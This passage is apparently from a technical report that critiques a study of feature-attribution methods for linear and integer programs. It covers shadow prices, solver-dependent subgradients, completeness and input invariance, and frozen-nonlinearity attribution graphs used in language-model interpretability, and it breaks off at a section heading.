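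The derivation needs a standard fact called complementary slackness, which *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) lists among its tools. For the factory, it means that a resource with some left over has a shadow price of zero, and that any product the factory makes sells for exactly what its resources are worth at the shadow prices:

wⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢAᵢⱼ whenever xⱼ > 0.

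Now change the data by small amounts dA, db and dw, so small that the same resources stay fully used and the same products stay at zero. The optimal value w·x changes by

x·dw + w·dx.

Only products that the factory makes can change in quantity, so we can replace their prices by the formula above, and w·dx becomes y·(A dx). Every resource with a positive shadow price stays fully used, so for those resources A dx = db − dA x. The total change is therefore

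x·dw + y·db − y·(dA x),

and the slopes are

∂O/∂wⱼ = xⱼ, ∂O/∂bᵢ = yᵢ, ∂O/∂Aᵢⱼ = −yᵢxⱼ,

where O is the objective map. If a product's price rises slightly, revenue rises by that amount on every unit sold. If each unit of product j needs slightly more of resource i, the plan needs xⱼ times as much extra, and each unit of the resource is worth yᵢ. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) gives the first two formulas for programs with a unique optimum and no redundant tight constraints, and *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (2020) derives the third.

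Steinmann and colleagues call the factory from the start of the report RO1. Its best plan, (0, 8), earns 16 and its shadow prices are (2, 0), so the formulas give these scores:

| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit of product 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour per unit of product 2 | 1 | −16 | −16 |
| Steel per unit of product 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steel per unit of product 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
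| Labour limit | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Steel limit | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of product 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of product 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The scores for A and b are those printed in the study. Its researchers object to the gradient here because the −16 for labour per unit is much larger in magnitude than the 2 for the labour limit, although both numbers belong to the same constraint. They find gradient times input more suitable, since it gives −16 and 16. But complementary slackness guarantees that, for every constraint of every such program, the scores in its row of A add up to minus the score of its limit, so this balance is not evidence that the method reveals anything about the factory.

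Integrated gradients gave reasonable scores only with a baseline near zero, in which every parameter was divided by 100. Dividing A, b and w by the same number changes neither the best plan nor the shadow prices, so by the formulas the gradient is the same along the whole line from this baseline to the input. Integrated gradients is then hardly a separate method from gradient times input, because its scores are the same except for a factor of 0.99.

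The zero for steel means that small changes in the stock do not affect the optimal value, although a stock below 8 kilos would force the factory to make less. Integrated gradients can account for this with a baseline that sets the steel stock to 0 and leaves all the other numbers unchanged. The optimal value then rises by 2 per kilo until the stock reaches 8 kilos and stays flat from 8 to 10, so steel scores 16.

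### Removing a constraint instead of setting a number to zero

Ordinary occlusion would set the steel stock to zero. The factory could then make nothing, so steel would again score 16, the same as labour, even though the plan leaves 2 kilos of steel unused. Setting an entry of b to zero makes that limit as tight as possible instead of removing it. Steinmann and colleagues therefore remove what they call meaningful structures: a whole resource, an edge of a graph or an item in a knapsack.

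Removing the steel constraint from RO1 changes nothing, so steel scores 0. Removing the labour constraint lets the factory make 10 units and earn 20, so labour scores 16 − 20 = −4. The negative sign is correct, since the labour limit reduces earnings by 4. The gradient gives the labour limit a positive score because it measures the effect of the hours available, whereas occlusion measures the effect of having a limit at all.

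The user has to choose the structures in advance, but can choose large ones. The researchers used large structures to explain a program that sizes the solar panels and battery of a small house over 8,760 hourly steps, with more than 40,000 variables. They scored each month's influence on the battery's capacity. April scored highest, with 7, followed by March with 5, while June, July, August and December scored 0. They find this pattern plausible because in spring and autumn the battery stores surplus energy from the day for the evening. Twelve scores are easier to read than 40,000, but the plausibility of the seasonal pattern is weak evidence that the scores are right.

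### When the solver decides the scores

In the edge case RO5, the factory has 10 hours of labour and 10 kilos of steel, and its other numbers are the same as in RO1. The best plan is to make 10 units of the second product, which uses up both resources and earns 20. The study's appendix lists these data under RO4 and gives A = (1 2; 2 1) for RO5, but the two rows are almost certainly swapped. RO5 as listed has many optimal plans and a value of 10, whereas the text describes a single optimum where both constraints meet an axis, and the printed scores require a plan with 10 units of the second product.

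The researchers expected both resources to receive similar scores, since both limit the plan in the same way. They report a gradient of 1.65 for labour and 0.35 for steel. They call such scores misleading and say they result from the implicit constraint, which none of the parameters describes.

The second product sells for 2 and needs one unit of each resource, so the shadow prices must add up to 2, and every split of 2 into two nonnegative numbers is valid. Near this point, the optimal value is 2 · min(b₁, b₂). One more hour alone adds nothing, because the steel runs out, and one hour fewer lowers the value by 2. The value therefore has a kink here and no gradient, just as min(x₁, x₂) has none where its inputs are equal. Any valid list of shadow prices is a subgradient, as *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* states for minimisation problems. A subgradient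 is one of several slopes that fit the function at the kink.

Steinmann and colleagues computed their derivatives with CVXPY, a Python tool for optimisation. They cite *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) for differentiating such programs. That paper explains that, at a point with no derivative, the software may be unable to solve the resulting system of equations exactly. It then returns a least-squares solution, which the paper describes as a heuristic quantity. The 1.65 and 0.35 may have arisen this way. Either way, other answers would also be valid, and the software determined which one was returned.

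The study's own integrated gradients support the same conclusion. They are 12.50 for the labour limit and 7.30 for the steel limit, which correspond to average shadow prices of 1.26 and 0.74. With the near-zero baseline, the same splits are valid everywhere on the line, so a solver that always returned the same split would have given 1.65 and 0.35 again. The study's solver must have returned different splits at different scales of the same problem.

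Occlusion gives both resources a score of zero in RO5 because, if either limit is removed, the other still holds production at 10 units. The researchers count this as a violation of sensitivity, but it is not one under the definition by Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires a nonzero score only if the output differs between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is the program without the labour constraint, the output is 20 for both. Occlusion cannot credit a pair of constraints when either one alone would be enough to limit production.

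### Edge 1 and the four cuts

Their main example of a sensitivity failure is MF1, a maximum-flow problem with seven edges. Edge 1 carries 7/9 of the flow, yet all the gradient-based methods give its capacity a score of zero. They classify MF1 as having a unique optimum, which is true of the flow but not of the shadow prices.

A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the target, and the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. We can recover the capacities by dividing the reported gradient-times-input scores by the gradients, except for edge 1, whose gradient is 0 and whose capacity we recover from its share of the flow. With these capacities, four cuts tie for the smallest total, 0.9. Raising one edge's capacity does not increase the maximum flow while a cut without that edge still limits it, so the optimal value has a kink. We can represent each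 of the four cuts as a vector with a 1 for each edge in the cut and a 0 for the rest, and any weighted average of these vectors is a valid gradient. The reported gradient is (0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.42, 0.09, 0.67, 0.59), which fits the following weights, apart from rounding.

| Edges in the cut | Capacities | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 + 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.09 |
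| 6 and 7 | 0.4 + 0.5 | 0.59 |

Edge 1 belongs only to the first cut, and the solver gave that cut no weight. If the solver had chosen only the first cut, edge 1 would have scored 1 and edges 3 to 7 would have scored 0. Edge 1's score of 0 therefore results from the solver's arbitrary choice of cut, and does not show that the gradient generally gives important edges a score of 0.

The same accident explains some odd scores for the matrix A, which in this problem encodes which edges meet at which node. The scores follow the formula −yᵢxⱼ, where yᵢ is the price of node i and xⱼ is the flow on edge j. The row for node 2 is all zeros because node 2 has a price of zero, which it has because edge 1's price is zero. Every score in the rows for nodes 3 and 4 is negative, at about −0.33 times each edge's flow for node 3 and about −0.42 times for node 4. The researchers consider this pattern unreasonable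 because most of the flow passes through node 2, but it follows from the formula.

The researchers argue more convincingly that a single entry of this matrix has no meaning by itself, since changing one entry from 1 to 1.01 would not describe a slightly different graph. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* makes the more general criticism that current explanation methods ignore the structure of the underlying optimisation problem.

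### Several optimal plans

The real data of RO4 seem to be A = (1 2; 2 1), limits of 10, and product prices of 1 and 2. With these data, the factory earns its maximum of 10 under any plan on the line segment between (0, 5) and (3⅓, 3⅓). The shadow prices are unique, at (1, 0). However, the gradient with respect to the product prices is the plan itself, so the first price's score can be anything from 0 to 3⅓, depending on which optimal plan the solver returns. The scores for the first row of A vary in the same way.

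In nearly all the cases with several optimal solutions, the scores for the solution map did not indicate that there was more than one. The researchers see an exception in the objective map of RO4, where they take the fact that only one constraint has a nonzero score as a sign of several optima. This sign is not reliable, because in RO1 only labour has a nonzero score and the optimal plan is unique.

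Solver choice can also affect occlusion. In one shortest-path case, two routes are equally short, and two other edges lie on neither route. When the researchers removed either of those edges, the solver switched from one shortest route to the other, so an irrelevant edge appeared to influence the solution. The route's length stayed the same, so occlusion of the objective map would have given both edges an attribution of zero.

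Steinmann and colleagues conclude that none of their methods satisfies implementation invariance on linear programs. This is arguable for the solution map. Two solvers that return different plans for the same data do not compute the same function, so the axiom does not apply to them. Steinmann and colleagues mention the related objection that a solver is not part of the model. Their conclusion is right for the objective map at the kinks, where two solvers can return the same value but different scores.

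Neural networks have the same weakness. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1. But software that defines the slope of ReLU at zero as 0 reports a slope of 0 at x = 0. The problem is probably less common in neural networks than in linear programs, because an image rarely lands exactly on a kink of a network, while a planner's round numbers and fully used capacities often put a linear program on one.

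Users can find out when shadow prices are not unique. According to *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions*, they are unique if some optimal plan is nondegenerate, meaning that no more constraints are tight than are needed to fix the plan. De Wolf and Smeers (2021), in *Generalized derivatives of the optimal value of a linear program*, characterise the range of valid slopes for the entries of A when there are several optimal plans or several lists of shadow prices. Solvers do not always give a warning. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, reports that a request for a shadow price can produce an error, a meaningless zero or a value that differs between solvers. The paper's software library reports such a quantity only if both the problem's form and the chosen solver can justify it.

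### Completeness in linear programs

The study also states that integrated gradients satisfies completeness for neural networks but not for linear programs. It gives no example of this failure, and completeness appears to hold for the objective map, judging by the study's own numbers.

In RO5, the scores for b are 12.50 and 7.30, which add up to 19.8, and the scores for A add up to −19.8. The study does not report the scores for w, but the formula gives 10 · (2 − 0.02) = 19.8 for the price of the second product and 0 for the other. All the scores together therefore add up to 19.8. The optimal value is 20 at the input and 0.2 at the baseline, where the plan is the same and the prices are a hundredth as high. The difference is also 19.8, so the scores satisfy completeness exactly. The solver's arbitrary split between labour and steel did not affect the sum.

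The MF1 results fit too. With a baseline that gives all edges the same capacity, only edges 6 and 7 had nonzero scores, 0.39 and 0.49. Their sum, 0.88, is the flow of 0.9 minus a baseline flow of 0.02, if each edge's baseline capacity was 0.01. The researchers call these scores misleading because all the edges are full. Along the line from this baseline, however, the cut through edges 1 and 2 has the same capacity as the cut through edges 6 and 7, and the solver seems to have used the second cut throughout.

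There is a general reason for this when A stays fixed and only b and w differ between the baseline and the input. If both programs have an optimum, so does every program on the line between them, and the optimal value changes continuously along that line. Its slopes therefore add up to the total change. When several solutions are tied, the solver's choice can move credit from one input to another but cannot change the sum, because all valid plans and shadow prices imply the same rate of change along the line wherever that rate is definite.

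Completeness can fail if A changes as well. Consider maximising x subject to ax ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The optimal value is 1 if a is 0, and 0 if a is positive. If the baseline is a = 0 and the input is a = 1, the slope is zero everywhere on the line between them except at the start, so integrated gradients gives a score of 0 even though the output fell by 1.

Failures are easier to find for the solution map. In a baseline for RO1 where the first product sells for 3 instead of 1, the best plan is (2, 6), which earns 18. As the price falls towards 1, this plan remains the best until the price reaches 2, where the best plan jumps to (0, 8) and stays there.

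| Map | At the baseline | At the input | Change | Integrated gradients for the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective map | 18 | 16 | −2 | −2 |
| Solution map, product 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Solution map, product 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The slope of the optimal value with respect to this price is the quantity of the first product, which is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1, and multiplying it by the price change of −2 gives −2, the correct change in the optimal value. The plan has a slope of zero on both halves, so integrated gradients misses the plan's jump between them. The study's claim is therefore right about the solution map but does not hold for linear programs in general.

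### Completeness in integer programs

In an integer program, the optimal value can jump even if A stays fixed. For example, a knapsack problem with a single item of weight 3 and value 5 has an optimal value of 0 when the capacity is below 3, and 5 when it is 3 or more. As the capacity rises from a baseline of 0 to 4, the slope of the optimal value is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Integrated gradients therefore gives the capacity a score of 0, although the optimal value rose by 5.

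If the solver may take part of the item, the problem becomes a linear program. The optimal value then rises by 5/3 per unit of capacity up to 3 and is flat afterwards. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 5/4, and multiplying it by 4 gives the full value of 5. Completeness therefore fails in the integer program because the decision must be a whole number.

This also affects how to read the knapsack case KS3. The knapsack has a capacity of 10, and the best choice is item 2, which weighs exactly 10 and is worth 15. Item 1 is worth 50 but cannot fit because it weighs 20. If item 2 became any heavier, the best value would drop from 15 to 7, while small changes to the other weights would not affect it. The true slopes of the best value are therefore zero for the other six weights and undefined for item 2's weight.

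The reported gradients are negative for items 1 and 2 and positive for items 3 to 7, as if making items 3 to 7 heavier would help. Steinmann and colleagues call the positive signs implausible and say that the nonzero score of item 1 violates the second part of sensitivity. The true slopes of the optimal value have neither fault. The scores must come from a substitute gradient, such as those devised for discrete solvers, so these failures are evidence about the substitute. Occlusion, which needs no slopes, gives item 2 a score of 8 (15 minus 7) and every other item 0.

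Overall, the researchers found gradient times input and occlusion the most reasonable of the four methods, especially in cases with a unique optimum.

### The two remaining properties

Steinmann and colleagues end their discussion of properties by claiming, in the passage quoted at the start of this report, that input invariance and linearity matter less for linear programs because they are especially desirable for network-like models. *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, published three years later by some of the same researchers, does not develop this claim, and it lists completeness as a general property but not input invariance or linearity.

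The conclusion does not follow, because a property that is especially desirable for one kind of model may also matter a great deal for another. The researchers call sensitivity "relevant for any kind of model" because basic relations between input and output should be visible in the scores, but they do not explain why this reasoning would not extend to input invariance and linearity. Their complaint about the gradient in RO1 even comes close to a demand for input invariance, since the size of the numbers in A and b depends partly on the units used to record them.

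## What a network-like structure adds to the case for each property

The way people build networks suggests a reason why each property might matter more for network-like models.

A network-like structure adds to the case for input invariance because preprocessing and the first layer do the same kind of arithmetic, so an engineer can move a step from one to the other. Suppose a program subtracts 100 from a pixel value and divides the result by 50, and a neuron then multiplies by 3 and adds a bias of 1. A pixel of 200 becomes 2, and the neuron outputs 7. To remove the normalisation step, the engineer can change the weight to 3/50 = 0.06 and the bias to 1 − 3 · 100/50 = −5. The neuron still outputs 0.06 · 200 − 5 = 7, and the predictions are the same for every picture, but gradient times input now gives the pixel 12 instead of 6. Pairs of equivalent networks therefore arise in ordinary engineering,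 even when nobody is trying to manipulate a heatmap.

The case for linearity is stronger for networks because they contain many sums. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the last layer, plus a constant. Many networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output. Ensembles average the outputs of several models. In each case, a linear method's scores for the parts add up to its scores for the whole, as long as no nonlinear step comes between the sum and the output.

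A linear program has no obvious first layer and no set of outputs to add up, which may be what Steinmann and colleagues had in mind.

### Linear attribution inside language models

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models rely heavily on these sums. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for drawing an "attribution graph" of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. The nodes include the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's internal features and its possible next tokens. Each edge has a score for one node's direct contribution to another.

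A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. It also normalises vectors by dividing them by a measure of their size. To make the contributions linear, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network whose features are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. They then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values for the given prompt, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The score of the edge from node s to node t is

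A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the slope of t's input with respect to a(s) while the nonlinear parts stay fixed. This is gradient times input, applied to features inside the network. The edges into a feature add up to the total input it receives before its activation threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues say that linearity makes attribution "a well-defined, principled operation". If the output is a weighted sum of the nodes and the baseline is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give each node its own term in the sum. The methods agree because the researchers have removed the nonlinearity that made them disagree.

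However, attribution that is made linear by holding parts of the model fixed violates implementation invariance. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂, where x₁ is an attention weight and x₂ is the value that the attention layer moves. At (1, 2), holding x₁ fixed gives the scores (0, 2). If another network computes the same product with the roles reversed, the scores are (2, 0). Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 1) for both. The violation may be acceptable to someone who wants to know how a network computes its output, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

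The missing attention scores matter in practice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain why a model attends to particular words. Each attention score, before it becomes a weight, is a product of two vectors, one from each position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, just as (a + b)(c + d) equals ac + ad + bc + bd.

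In the example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle contributed to the relevant scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on the first "Sally" in selected attention heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. But in this version of the method, attributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the researchers warn that its scores may apply only very close to the given prompt.

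Work from 2026 still uses the frozen construction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies it to language models, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) to a model that also accepts images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. DifFRACT freezes only the denominator of the normalisation and recomputes the mean, which is already linear in the input. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) concentrate on why each attention head attends where it does, a question that freezing leaves open.

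*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the idea to entire models without a transcoder. Golden freezes the nonlinear factors for one input and multiplies the remaining slopes by the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. This reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary slopes, taken without freezing, do not reproduce it. The match follows from the construction, so it does not show that the scores predict what would happen if the prompt changed. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs' predictions of such changes by perturbing features, and the results were generally consistent, with some deviations.

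Golden's decomposition works because many open-weight language models have no biases in their linear layers. A bias would add a constant, like the 1 in 2x + 1, that multiplying slopes by inputs cannot reproduce. But without biases, a model has no obvious way to compensate for a constant shift in its inputs.

### Which recodings a language model can absorb

The numbers assigned to tokens are a convention. If the tokens are renumbered, reordering the rows of the embedding table to match restores every prediction. The model does no arithmetic with these numbers, so researchers attribute outputs to the embeddings instead. Adding the same vector m to every token's embedding is equivalent to shifting pixel values.

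Most current open-weight models cannot absorb such a shift. They commonly use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this removes a rescaling of the input but not a shift. Adding biases to the linear layers would not be enough, because m also changes the denominator by an amount that depends on the token. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, so it removes only shifts that are equal in every entry, which is one dimension out of thousands.

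An uncompensated shift of the origin can have a large effect on a language model. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer and added it to the hidden state at every position, for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small matrices to the weights, reached 0.745. The vectors were trained to be useful, so a random shift might have a much smaller effect.

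Some transformers can absorb shifts. OpenAI's GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, so subtracting m from every position vector cancels a shift of m in the embeddings. GPT-2 also uses the embedding table to compute its output logits, but the shift adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Vision transformers of the original design can absorb any shift in an image, even one that varies between pixels, because each patch has its own position vector.

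Models with RMSNorm can absorb other recodings of the embeddings. If someone doubles every embedding and the matrices through which each layer adds to the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs), every vector in the stream doubles and the normalisation removes the factor. Such models can also absorb rotations, because a rotation does not change a vector's length. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's weights and its activations between blocks without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) adds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. If RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, those factors must first be merged into the next weight matrix, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

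These recodings have the following effects for an embedding with coordinates (3, 1) and slopes (1, 1). The last row assumes a model that can absorb the shift.

| Recoding | Embedding | Slopes | Gradient times input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Doubling | (6, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Rotation by 45° | (2.83, −1.41) | (1.41, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| Shift by (−1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

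Rotation makes the scores of individual coordinates arbitrary, but it doesn't change their sum, so a score for the whole token is unaffected. Rotation and rescaling also leave a zero baseline unchanged. The structural argument for input invariance therefore applies to current language models, but mostly for rotations and rescalings. The shifts that Kindermans and colleagues used are more relevant to image models.

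### A ReLU unit is a linear program

The main objection to the structural argument is that networks and linear programs overlap. A ReLU unit with weight w, input u and bias c returns the solution of this linear program:

minimise z subject to z ≥ wu + c and z ≥ 0.

The smallest permitted z is the larger of wu + c and 0, which is ReLU(wu + c). With w = 2, u = 3 and c = −1, the smallest z is 5. Adding 1 to the input and lowering the bias by w to compensate gives u = 4 and c = −3, and the smallest z is still 5. The bias construction therefore works in a linear program as it does in a network.

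This extends to whole networks. Steinmann and colleagues show a ReLU network that balances a pole on a cart, next to an equivalent linear program with constraints for each layer. The choice of objective matters. For the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at (3, 1), let z₁ and z₂ stand for the two inner units and z₃ for the output. Minimising z₃ alone gives 0, because the solver can raise z₂ above its correct value of 1. Minimising 2z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ gives the correct values, 3, 1 and 1, because raising z₂ then adds more to the objective than the resulting fall in z₃ removes. The network's output is then part of the optimal decision, not the optimal value.

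Conversely, a ReLU network can compute the optimal value of some linear programs exactly. For the factory whose best plan is to make 8 units of the second product, fix the constraints and let the prices w₁ and w₂ vary. The best plan is always at a corner of the feasible region, so the optimal value is

max(0, 5w₁, 2w₁ + 6w₂, 8w₂).

At the prices (1, 2), this is 16. Since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p), a few ReLU units can compute it. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (2026) proves that, in general, the optimal value is piecewise linear in the objective's coefficients, and *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) states that every piecewise linear map is a composition of linear maps (with constants), minima and maxima. The optimal value is not piecewise linear in A, however, which limits the overlap. For example, the largest x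 with ax ≤ 1 is 1/a for positive a, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

When a solver and a network compute exactly the same optimal value function, implementation invariance requires the factory's prices to receive the same scores in both cases. A property of those scores therefore cannot matter more for the network than for the solver. Anyone who wants a property's importance to depend on the model's structure has to give up implementation invariance, as the researchers who freeze attention patterns do.

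### What counts as an input

A better explanation of the difference is that people usually score different quantities in the two kinds of model. In a network, they score the input and hold the weights and biases fixed. In their study of linear programs, Steinmann and colleagues treat all the numbers in A, b and w as inputs. The table shows how this choice affects the ReLU unit by comparing its two versions, with u = 3, c = −1 and with u = 4, c = −3, under three choices of input.

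| Inputs | Held fixed | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | w and c | 2 and 2 | 6 and 8 |
| b = wu + c | Nothing | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| w, u and c | Nothing | (3, 2, 1) and (4, 2, 1) | (6, 6, −1) and (8, 8, −3) |

If only u is an input, the two versions are different models that receive the same information in different encodings. Input invariance requires equal scores, so the gradient passes and gradient times input fails. If the input is b, both versions are the same model with the same input, 5, and there is nothing to test. If w, u and c are all inputs, the same model receives two different inputs. The bias no longer adjusts the model to compensate for a new encoding, because it is now one of the quantities being explained. There is little reason to expect equal scores, because the bias differs between the two cases, even though the joint change in u and c could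 be described as a transformation of the data that preserves the output.

The distinction between inputs and fixed parameters also matters for linearity. Two networks with different weights are two functions of the same picture, so they can be added. If all the data of a linear program are inputs, every program of a given size is the same function evaluated at a different point, so changing the data does not produce a second model to add. Two programs are different models only if some of their data are fixed.

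This answer is compatible with implementation invariance, because it depends on what the function's inputs are and not on how a computer evaluates the function. It also lets the user choose which quantities to treat as inputs. People can hold A and w fixed in a linear program and score only b, or they can score a network's weights, as Kim did when ranking attention heads. The network-like structure indicates which quantities people usually hold fixed, and therefore how often equivalent pairs and useful sums will occur.

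### Optimisation layers

Some neural networks include a linear program as a layer. The earlier layers compute some of the program's data, a solver finds the optimal plan, and later layers can use the plan. To train such a model, the software multiplies the slopes of the solver's output by the slopes of the layers before it.

Suppose a layer before the linear program predicts 4 hours of labour for each member of the factory's staff. With 2 staff, the factory has 8 hours and earns 16. Each hour is worth 2, so the gradient with respect to staff is 4 · 2 = 8. If the records instead leave out one permanent employee, the input becomes 1 and the layer computes 4 · 1 + 4, which is still 8 hours. The gradient stays at 8, but gradient times input falls from 16 to 8. Input invariance is relevant here because the layer has a bias that can offset the shift in the input.

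The solver's arbitrary choices also carry over to the combined model. With 2.5 staff, the factory is in the situation of RO5, where the shadow price of labour can be anything from 0 to 2. The layers before the solver have a definite slope of 4, but the slope reported for staff can therefore be anything from 0 to 8.

### Networks trained on a linear program

*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, by Busch and colleagues, combines the two models differently, by training a network to predict some property of a candidate plan x. The paper calls each choice of property an encoding:

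| Encoding | Output for a plan x |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1 if the plan satisfies every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Gain–penalty | The plan's earnings, or for an infeasible plan the earnings of the nearest feasible plan, reduced according to the distance |
| Boundary distance | The smallest entry of b − Ax, which is negative if the plan breaks a constraint |
| Absolute boundary distance | The same number without its sign |
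| Vertex distance | The distance to the nearest corner of the feasible region |

Busch and colleagues compared integrated gradients, the gradient, LIME and a form of feature permutation, which scores an input by randomly changing its value and measuring the effect. Most experiments used 100,000 random plans, about half of them feasible. In the main example, a craftswoman divides her day between making tables and wooden horses, with limited time, wood and storage.

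LIME and the gradient gave very similar results when LIME sampled plans close to the one being explained. Busch and colleagues conjecture that the two converge as the samples approach the plan, except that LIME's penalty shrinks its results. Feature permutation behaved differently because it ignores the direction of a change. At a maximum, the gradient is zero, but feature permutation gives a positive score because any change lowers the output.

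Some scores describe the trained network rather than the linear program. The exact feasibility function is flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps at it, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The network replaces the jump with a steep slope, so its gradients near the boundary are nonzero. Busch and colleagues argue that the ratios of these gradients can still be informative, but the sizes of the gradients depend on how closely the network fits the jump.

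The largest experiment had 10,000 variables and 30 constraints. The network did much better than always predicting the most common class, but many of its predictions were wrong. The paper reports some sensible patterns from integrated gradients and the gradient, but did not find LIME or feature permutation useful at this size. The evidence for the approach is therefore weaker for large programs than for small ones.

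Choosing a baseline was again a problem for integrated gradients. Busch, Zečević and colleagues (2022) had already noted in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* that this problem extends beyond images. For the craftswoman, a baseline of zero means doing no work. A corner of the feasible region may be a more useful comparison, but then she must decide which corner. The 2025 paper concludes that an appropriate choice is often not obvious.

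In the factory example, changing the baseline reverses the sign of one product's score. For the plan (1, 6), the labour left over is 8 − 7 = 1 and the steel left over is 10 − 8 = 2, so the boundary distance is 1, the smaller of the two. With a baseline of no production, integrated gradients gives the two products scores of −1 and −6, because making them uses up labour. With the optimal plan (0, 8) as the baseline, the scores are −1 and 2. The second product's score is positive because the plan makes 2 fewer units of it than the baseline.

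The smaller of two numbers p and q is p − ReLU(p − q), so the boundary distance is already a small network, and this calculation doesn't require a trained one. The network's first layer has weights −A and biases b, and the biases can absorb a shift in the plan. If the factory records the second product as the amount above 5 units, the plan becomes (1, 1), the limits become 3 and 5, and the output is still 1. A zero baseline now means making 5 units of the second product, and the scores become −1 and −1.

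ParamLP, an experiment in the 2025 paper, treats b as an input along with x, so b can no longer be adjusted to offset a shift in x. The experiment uses a baseline of 0 for x and 0.1 for every entry of b, because a baseline of 0 for both would lie exactly on the boundary between feasible and infeasible plans. For an infeasible plan, the limit of the violated constraint received the most credit among the entries of b.

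## Input invariance tested on optimisation models: origins and units

Adding a constant to every limit of the factory RO1 changes the problem. With one more hour of labour and one more kilo of steel, the limits are 9 and 11, the best plan is to make 9 units of the second product, and revenue rises from 16 to 18. In the digit experiment, the first-layer biases cancelled the shift, but the standard form Ax ≤ b has no separate constant that could cancel it, because b is the input.

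### A shift that a linear program can absorb

The missing constant can come from the decision variables. Hold A and w fixed and, as in the boundary-distance example, record the second product as the amount z beyond 5 units, perhaps because a standing order covers the first 5. Substituting x₂ = z + 5 gives

maximise x₁ + 2z + 10 subject to x₁ + z ≤ 3, 2x₁ + z ≤ 5, x₁ ≥ 0 and z ≥ −5.

The limits are again 3 and 5. The lower bound of −5 and the constant 10 compensate for the shift, as the adjusted biases did in the network. The best plan is now x₁ = 0 and z = 3, which is still 8 units and earns 16. In general, if a modeller measures the decisions from a reference plan s, the limits shift by −As, and the new objective map O₂ satisfies O₂(b − As) = O(b). Kindermans and colleagues imposed this condition on their pair of networks, so we can apply their test to the labour limit.

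| Method | Limits (8, 10) | Limits (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 16 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 16 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of no labour and no steel | 16 | 16 |
| Occlusion, limit set to zero | 16 | 6 |
| Occlusion, constraint removed | −4 | −4 |

The results match those for images. The missing 10 is in the constant, which belongs to no input and so gets no score. The last row is new. It supports the form of occlusion that Steinmann and colleagues devised for linear programs, because removing a constraint has the same effect in every encoding, whereas setting its limit to zero means no labour in one encoding and 5 hours in the other.

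The gradient passes only because A and w were held fixed. If they are inputs too, the slope for the second product's price is the recorded quantity, which falls from 8 to 3. The 3 would mislead a planner, because raising the price by 1 would bring in 8 more. The slope leaves out the 5 that come from the standing order, whose revenue is now a fixed 10 in the program.

### Zeros with a meaning

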